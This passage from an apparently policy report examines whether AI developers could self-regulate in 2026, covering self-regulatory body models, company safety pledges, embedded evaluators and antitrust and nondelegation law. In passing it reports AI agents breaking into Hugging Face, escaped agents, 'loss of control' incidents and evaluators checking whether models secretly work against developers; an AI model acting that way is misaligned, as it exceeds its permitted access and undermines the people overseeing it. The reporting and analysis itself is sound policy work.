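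The example leaves out the value of being first. If the customers who leave during those 30 days stay away for a year, waiting costs $7 billion, and the sanction would have to exceed $14 billion. But the example also overstates the gain from cheating by treating all lost revenue as lost profit, since a developer saves the cost of serving the customers it loses.

The condition does not include harm to outsiders, so the developer's gain is $0.58 billion whether the faulty model would write rude emails or help someone start an epidemic. A regulator could instead base the sanction on the possible harm, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth.

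Repeated dealings could make compliance easier to sustain. Suppose the shared limit is worth $50 million a month to each developer because it prevents incidents that would bring lawsuits and harsher laws. If one breach ends the agreement, the developer that cheated loses those monthly benefits, which cancel out its $0.58 billion gain within a year. This deters cheating only if rivals would notice the breach and the developer expects to be competing with them on similar terms a year later. A developer that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead has much less reason to preserve the agreement.

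### Why a self-regulatory body may not look very hard

A self-regulatory body chooses how often to investigate and how severely to punish, and its members may prefer rare investigations and light punishments. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) shows why, using a mathematical model of a body that polices fraud among financial agents such as brokers.

A broker who invests a customer's money can pocket part of the return by underreporting it. If investigations are frequent, fear of punishment keeps the broker honest, and customers can insist on low fees. If investigations are rare, customers have to let the broker keep a larger share of an honestly reported return, so that cheating is not worth the risk. Competition cannot reduce this share, because customers would expect a cheaper broker to cheat. A self-regulatory body that serves its members will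 therefore investigate less often than customers would like, and its members will earn more even if none of them cheats.

DeMarzo and colleagues then added to their model a government that can also investigate. The body responds by enforcing just enough to keep the government out. This works even if the government is less efficient at investigating than the body. The laboratory experiment in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* supported these predictions, although players in a laboratory face much simpler choices than companies do. Similarly, the brokers' regulator brought more cases against large dealers in 1995, after the SEC began to investigate.

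Several of the assumptions fail for AI:

- The customer is the person cheated, and can demand better terms. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering what OpenAI's agents might do to it, so it had no terms to improve. AI developers may therefore have even less reason than brokers to want strict enforcement.
- An investigation settles whether somebody cheated. Tests for dangerous capabilities are much less conclusive.
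- The body treats its members as a group with the same interests. AI developers that have fallen behind might want strict inspections of the leader, which could make the body tougher than the model predicts.
- The government is able to step in. CAISI cannot inspect a developer that refuses, so a lax AI body would have little to fear from it. Congress could change that.

*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) describes another drawback of self-regulation. In the paper, customers can also punish an agent for a bad result by taking their business elsewhere, without proving that anyone cheated. Investigations by a self-regulatory body can replace some of this pressure, which benefits the agents and leaves customers worse off. Similarly, an AI developer could respond to an accident by pointing to its certificate, and customers who would otherwise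 have left might stay.

### What companies did with their 2023 promises

Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

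The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest with 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

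A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some of the 11 companies do little model training and have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies have a deadline, such as six months after making a promise, to publish what they have done to keep it.

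The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. This is weak evidence that the Forum helped, because its members were also among the first to sign and had the most advanced models to write about. The study also cannot show what any company would have done without the commitments.

None of the eight commitments required a company to delay or withhold a model, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a company would keep a promise that cost it a month's sales.

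### The pause pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of capability and the protections each level needed. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous AI development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced an automatic trigger with more flexible responses. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argued that careful developers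 would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reports another reason for the change, that governments had come to care more about competitiveness while safety had made little progress in Washington.

The argument about competitors is partly sound, because breaking the pledge carried no penalty and keeping it could have been very expensive. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a company has the most reason to accept such an argument when its own limit is about to become inconvenient. The argument is also much weaker against a limit that binds every developer.

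The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four more revisions by 8 July. Rivals can hardly rely on a limit that its author can rewrite every few weeks, even if these changes were harmless or improved the policy.

Anthropic also decides whether it has reached its own thresholds, so it would be the judge of whether to trigger any pause that depended on them. METR, a testing organisation, agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve.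 The company said it based this on its expectations of future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

### What the companies held back in 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September without a legal order, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

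Anthropic also decided on its own to delay its next main training run by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to working on safeguards, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

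These decisions are better evidence than the 2023 commitments because they probably cost the companies money. But both companies chose when to stop and what would count as safe enough to continue. OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and another attack could have brought more lawsuits and new laws. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the FTC had opened an investigation of the whole industry. In November California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may have held back its model out of self-interest, much as chemical companies prevented explosions but not pollution.

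Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after a share sale that raised $81 billion, so it had the money to wait. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic could also lose six weeks and still be well ahead of its old schedule.

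### Have the companies let evaluators in?

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. These evaluators, whom OpenAI calls embedded assessors, could make a breach of shared limits much easier to detect, though they have no power to punish one.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined confidential information from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

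Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

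METR's November reports show how much redactions can matter. They came from an earlier arrangement, separate from the September promise, that gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast its research was accelerating. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

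OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, checking whether models secretly work against their developers.
- METR is examining a single large training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's own proposal.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of how its models behave, and cannot publish results about models used only inside the company.
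- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and can report what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo is allowed to tell the public about these limits. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticized the fact that, by her account, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

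A more serious gap is that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors may therefore find dangerous behaviour in a model but miss a breach of those rules by the company.

Employees could report such breaches, as the engineers at Peach Bottom did. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to help an evaluator.

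### Two ways to read the record

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. On a hopeful reading of 2026, they are already willing. Two fierce competitors held back valuable work and began to admit outsiders, although no law required them to. They would give up less under a shared limit, since their rivals would have to wait too.

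The other reading is that developers stop when it suits them. Anthropic withdrew the promise that could have forced it to pause, and OpenAI narrowed its promise of access when it had to negotiate the details. Both companies kept control over when to resume. This reading fits the broken and weakened promises better, but developers have never had a shared limit, so it does not prove that one would fail.

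A developer would provide much better evidence that it would keep to shared limits by obeying one it had not written, after outsiders ruled against it and while a rival was about to release a competing model. The evidence would be stronger still if the developer publicly disagreed with the ruling and had no recent scandal. If the developer released its model despite the ruling and remained a member of the body, the pessimists would be right to doubt that shared limits hold under competition.

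A partial test could come in January. If a rival has released a better model by then and Anthropic's safeguards are still not ready, keeping Amodei's promise to extend the delay will hurt Anthropic commercially. OpenAI faces a similar choice over GPT-6.1 Astra. If it releases the model soon after a competitor's launch, without evidence that the model's behaviour has improved, that would suggest the September decision was mostly about timing.

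## What antitrust law lets competitors agree on their own

If Anthropic extends its training delay in January, it won't break antitrust law, because a company may normally decide by itself to sell less. The same delay could be illegal if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to wait for each other. A self-regulatory body therefore faces the most legal risk when it gets rivals to hold back their models together or excludes a firm that refuses, which is also when it could do the most good.

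### Two ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. In those cases, the plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the defendants cannot argue that their prices were fair.

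Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement seriously harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, perhaps by improving the product, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases. Those who win collect three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst offences as crimes.

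A joint slowdown could fall into the first group. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a slowdown as an agreement to limit output, which is illegal per se if it has no other purpose. Developers would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each chose its own release dates. The table sorts what a body might do by legal risk, assuming no statute or government agreement backs the body.

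| What the members agree to do | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of escaped agents, jailbreaks and attacks | Low | Technical reports need not reveal prices or plans |
| Write a common safety test | Low, if the process is fair | Members could design the test to fail a rival |
| Certify models that pass | Moderate | Buyers may come to treat the certificate as essential |
| Withhold any model that fails | High | Each member gives up its freedom to release |
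| Delay all new models for a fixed period | Very high | The agreement limits output directly |
| Refuse to deal with firms that stay out | Very high | The members are boycotting a competitor |

The details of an agreement can change its place in the table. An incident report that mentions when the developer plans to release its next model gives rivals commercial information they should not have. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* puts discussions of training budgets and model capabilities closer to violating antitrust law than reports of vulnerabilities.

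### Boycotts by private regulators

In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a boycott organized by American dress designers was illegal, even if the copying it was meant to stop was also illegal. The designers had formed a guild in the 1930s after complaining that other manufacturers were copying their designs. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies, and about 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The guild sent its own shoppers into stores, held hearings on whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who supplied a banned shop. The Court objected that the guild had set up a private government with its own courts. An AI body that punished cloud providers for hosting uncertified models would have to explain how it differed from the guild.

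Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, was not a member of the New York Stock Exchange but had private telephone lines to firms that were. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines and would not tell him why. His business suffered badly. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled that the exchange had broken antitrust law. The exchange's statutory duty to regulate its members might have excused the order if the exchange had given Silver notice, reasons and a hearing.

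A fair hearing does not excuse a boycott that no statute supports. The Supreme Court said so in 1985, in a case about a stationery wholesaler's expulsion from a buying cooperative. It also said that courts should treat an expulsion as automatically illegal mainly when the group has market power or controls something a competitor needs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together might well have market power. Expulsion would hurt a developer's business if it cut off access to cloud computing, but probably not much if the developer only lost a seat on a committee.

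The antitrust risk of refusing to certify a product depends largely on whether customers can still use it without a certificate. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer said that the American Gas Association had unfairly refused to approve its burner and that gas companies would not supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer sue. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled for the institute, which had delayed certifying a company's rods for oil pumps but left buyers free to use them. A self-regulatory body could therefore probably refuse to certify an AI model as long as customers and cloud providers could decide for themselves whether to use or host it, though the certificate would then have much less force.

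### Why public safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Defendants can argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition is dangerous. Only Congress can exempt an industry on the ground that competition there is dangerous.

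The developers' main argument for a joint slowdown is uncomfortably similar: they say racing one another makes them take too little care. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another points to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that keep competitors out.

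Some safety arguments could still succeed. If a common test helped hospitals identify reliable models, more hospitals might buy one, and a court could count that as a benefit to competition. The defence is weakest for the dangers that worry people most, such as an epidemic, because a court would find it harder to count the benefit of protecting people who had never bought a model.

A closer precedent for a joint delay is the 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to hold back equipment that would reduce exhaust fumes. The carmakers settled without admitting it. Their alleged delay would have made the public less safe, whereas an AI pause is meant to make it safer. A judge might sympathise with that distinction and still feel bound by the 1978 decision.

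### Standards written by interested members

A private body can also break the law by letting some members use its standards against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a boiler safety code that most states had adopted. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low, and Hydrolevel had begun to sell a rival device with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive who was vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee helped draft a letter asking the society whether a delay was acceptable. The subcommittee's chairman, who had also helped with the letter, wrote a reply suggesting that a delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers.

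In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for its volunteers' scheme because they had appeared to speak for it, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. An AI body would face the same risk whenever an engineer on loan from one developer interpreted a test that another had failed.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether its electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law, should allow plastic tubing for wires in more kinds of building. Steel-tubing companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic-tubing company $3.8 million before tripling, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Antitrust law lets companies lobby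 a government for rules that hurt their competitors, but that protection does not cover packing a private association's meeting. The Court was more favourable to standards based on expert judgement, if the body's procedures stop interested members from biasing the result.

### How much supervision creates an exemption

A state can exempt its own regulators from federal antitrust law, but if people who work in an industry control its regulator, the exemption applies only when state officials actively supervise that regulator. The supervisor must review the substance of the regulator's decisions, not just the procedure, and have the power to veto or change them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the state's dental board did not qualify for the exemption. Dentists held six of the board's eight seats, and it had sent at least 47 letters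 ordering other businesses to stop whitening teeth after they began offering the service for less.

That decision is about state regulators. A federally supervised SRO would get its exemption from an act of Congress, but the quality of supervision would matter too. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), investors challenged the fixed commissions that stockbrokers charged. The Supreme Court ruled that the exchange was exempt, largely because the SEC had authority over commissions and had actively used it.

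Encouragement from officials does not exempt competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that the government had known about the plan and approved. The Supreme Court said the informal approval gave them no immunity. This matters to SAFA because the White House told SAFA's founders to agree on standards among themselves.

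### Protections already in the law

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge a standards body's work under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC is liable only for a plaintiff's actual losses, rather than triple that amount. The law covers writing standards and using them to certify products. To qualify, the body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. A body run by three developers would struggle to show that it meets these requirements. The protection does not cover the member companies that take part in writing the standards. A related law gives similar protection to joint research ventures, but it excludes most agreements that restrict what the partners research on their own.

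Developers could also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. In 2014 the department used such a letter to approve a platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Companies can learn the department's position this way before they spend money on a plan, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. The department can also change its position, as it did in 2020 when it revised the views in a 2015 letter about patents in technical standards.

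Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act offer stronger protection. The president, or an official acting for him, must find that there may be a direct threat to national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must then find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Government officials sponsor the agreement, supervise the meetings and keep records, and the agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it. Companies have a defence against antitrust claims over actions they took to carry out the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

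Thomas suggests this route for starting an SRO before Congress acts. It might even cover a joint delay, if the attorney general accepted that no less restrictive measure would work. A developer could still refuse to sign, or could leave later.

Congress can exempt conduct from antitrust law directly, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange technical information about cyber threats. The Act expressly does not permit boycotts or the exchange of plans for future competition. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House voted to extend it to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November.

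### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The treaty exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to and leaves substantial competition. Developers could argue that a common safety test meets these conditions. A general pause would be harder to defend as technical progress. The Commission's 2023 guidelines treat some environmental and social standards leniently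 if anyone can take part and outsiders remain free to ignore them. This approach might be a useful model for AI.

### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Dario Amodei accepted that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and might need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Three days later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that his company, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver to work together on safety. Both could be right, because Lehane was talking about safety discussions, which carry little risk if the companies are careful, while Amodei also wanted the companies to pace development.

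By October, AI companies had made a more ambitious request, asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

The bill that has made the most progress comes from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays Bloomberg, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Under the reported terms, two developers could tell each other that their agents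 had escaped, but could not agree to stop training until they knew why.

Some opponents think the companies are using safety to protect their position. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, call Amodei's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accuses the large American developers of forming a cartel, told a Toronto conference that the request should raise red flags. He also said the public and governments should lead the response (Karadeglia and Lord, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026).

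It is fair to call an agreement to delay products a cartel, but not everything the companies have discussed fits that description. A shared test for biological weapons doesn't raise prices or stop Cohere from selling its models. Gomez's accusation would be much stronger if the developers persuaded cloud providers to require a certificate that only those developers could afford. Cohere also competes with them, so it would benefit if each had to slow down on its own.

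The FTC and the Justice Department differ in tone. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established firms from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that nobody had asked for one by 17 September. Woodward was considering whether to update a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law.

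Developers would benefit from antitrust guidance. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) describes it as advice on how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls. Most of the experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also preferred guidance to an exemption.

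On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*, drawing on the Associated Press, reports that the plaintiffs accept the safety case for a pause but object to companies arranging one among themselves.

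The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. Sam Altman and Musk publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, but agreeing with an essay is not the same as promising to delay a model. Anthropic announced its own delay more than two months later, and it could also cite METR's estimate that its development was speeding up. But even a weak case can be expensive to defend, and company lawyers may now advise against meetings that would be legal.

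### Which safety limits could developers agree on now

Developers could start with limits that each company sets for itself. They could agree on a test for whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, publish their results in the same form, and let the body certify models that pass. Each developer could then announce the score at which it would withhold a model. This would carry fairly little antitrust risk as long as each developer chose its own score and remained free to change it. Customers could see which companies had set lax limits, and the FTC could act against a company that deceived customers about its limit.

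A shared rule against releasing any model that failed the test would be riskier. The developers' best defence would be that the rule set a minimum product standard and did not limit how many models anyone could sell. The rule should therefore cover one well-defined danger, use an objective test open to every developer, and let a company release its model as soon as the model passed. The developers would still be wise to get a business review letter first. Even then, a court might decide that they had agreed to restrict output and refuse to consider that the rule was meant to prevent an epidemic.

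Developers should not agree among themselves to a six-month pause, a cap on the computing power used for training, or a boycott of firms that refuse to join. The Defense Production Act might protect a temporary pause or cap among willing companies, if the administration wanted one. A lasting arrangement needs an antitrust exemption from Congress, and binding unwilling companies requires a statute.

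## What power a government may hand to a private body

A statute could protect AI developers from antitrust claims and make unwilling companies join an SRO. But once the law makes a private body's rules binding, a company that dislikes them can argue in court that Congress has given the body power that only public officials may hold. A voluntary body such as SAFA is not open to this challenge, because its members can leave.

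### Two coal laws

In 1935 Congress let the larger coal companies write labour rules for the smaller ones. If producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal and representatives of more than half the miners agreed on maximum working hours, every company in the scheme had to follow them. Joining was nominally voluntary, but companies that stayed out paid a 15% tax on their sales, while members paid 1.5%. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private people whose interests could conflict with those of their competitors.

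Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of producers now proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Companies that stayed out still faced a heavy tax. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), because the commission made the decisions and the producers only helped.

The private nondelegation doctrine rests largely on these two cases. A private body may draft rules, gather evidence and give advice, but a public agency must decide. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a body that could forbid Cohere to release a model, the arrangement would resemble the 1935 law, whereas a body that could only propose a rule to the Commerce Department would fit the 1937 law.

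A law that lets a private body write rules can be unconstitutional even if a government official must approve them. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let trade associations write codes for their industries, subject to the president's approval, because Congress had given him almost no guidance on what to approve. Courts have been much more lenient since, but a law telling an agency to approve rules that make AI "safe" would be easier to defend if it also named the dangers those rules should address.

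### The horse-racing authority

Horse racing has produced the most litigation over how much the supervising agency must decide itself. In 2020 Congress empowered a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC supervised the authority but could not review its policy judgments, as the Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* explains. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the authority's rulemaking unconstitutional for that reason. Congress quickly amended the law to let the FTC repeal, add to or change the authority's rules. Every appeals court that has considered the amended version has accepted it.

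The courts still disagree about enforcement. In *Natl Horsemen's Benevolent v. Black* (2024), Judge Duncan wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's enforcement powers were unlawful. The authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek injunctions in court without approval from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to American Farriers Journal's *Fifth Circuit Court Again Rules HISA Unconstitutional*. The FTC could overturn a sanction, but only after the authority had carried out its searches and prosecuted the case.

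In 2023 the Sixth Circuit saw the same law differently, pointing out that the FTC could use its power over the rules to make the authority get permission before suing anyone. The FTC had not done so, and the judges disagreed about whether an agency's unused power counts as control. An AI statute could avoid this dispute by including the permission requirement.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, about a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission calculate how much telephone companies must pay into a subsidy fund. The Court found that the agency was in charge, even though the agency's rules treated the company's figures as approved if officials did nothing for 14 days. Three days later the Court set aside all three appeals courts' rulings on horse racing and told those courts to reconsider. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reports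 that two of them had done so by June 2026 and reached opposite results.

| Date | Appeals court | Rulemaking by the authority | Enforcement by the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Unlawful | Not considered |
| March 2023 | Sixth Circuit | Lawful after the amendment | Lawful |
| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Lawful after the amendment | Unlawful |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
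| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Lawful | Lawful |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Lawful | Unlawful |

In its latest opinion, the Fifth Circuit (2026) reissued its earlier decision and added a section explaining why *Consumers' Research* did not change the result. That case, which concerned telephone service, is a poor guide to enforcement because the company involved calculated charges and did not search or fine anyone.

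The losing parties in both cases have gone back to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and others are challenging the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The FTC is challenging the Fifth Circuit's ruling against the private authority, whose role it describes as helping the FTC enforce the statute. Supreme Court Report, an unofficial site that tracks the Court's cases, estimated in September that the FTC's petition had a 62% chance of being heard, compared with about 4% for an ordinary petition. A decision would matter a great deal to an AI SRO because its examiners would also need to demand records and impose penalties.

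Until then the law differs from place to place. Mondaq notes that an injunction protects Louisiana's racing industry from the authority while the same law applies in Kentucky. Such differences would cause many more problems for AI, because developers sell the same model across the country. A developer that won an injunction in Texas could release its model while its rivals waited for approval.

### Expelling a broker before the SEC has looked

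FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage, of taking more than $54.5 million from its customers through excessive fees and misuse of their funds, according to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. In 2022 FINRA punished the firm and ordered it to stop. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA itself was unconstitutional. While the case was pending, FINRA decided that Alpine was disobeying the order and began a fast-track procedure to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

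In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or Alpine had let the time for an appeal run out (Stradley Ronon, *D.C. Circuit Ruling*). Otherwise Alpine might win at the SEC after it had already closed. FINRA could still hold its hearing. The court did not treat Alpine's right to ask the SEC for a temporary stay as an adequate substitute for full review.

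All three judges agreed on that point, but they split 2–1 over FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The majority left the larger questions undecided. The ruling was also preliminary, so the court found only that Alpine was likely to win on this point.

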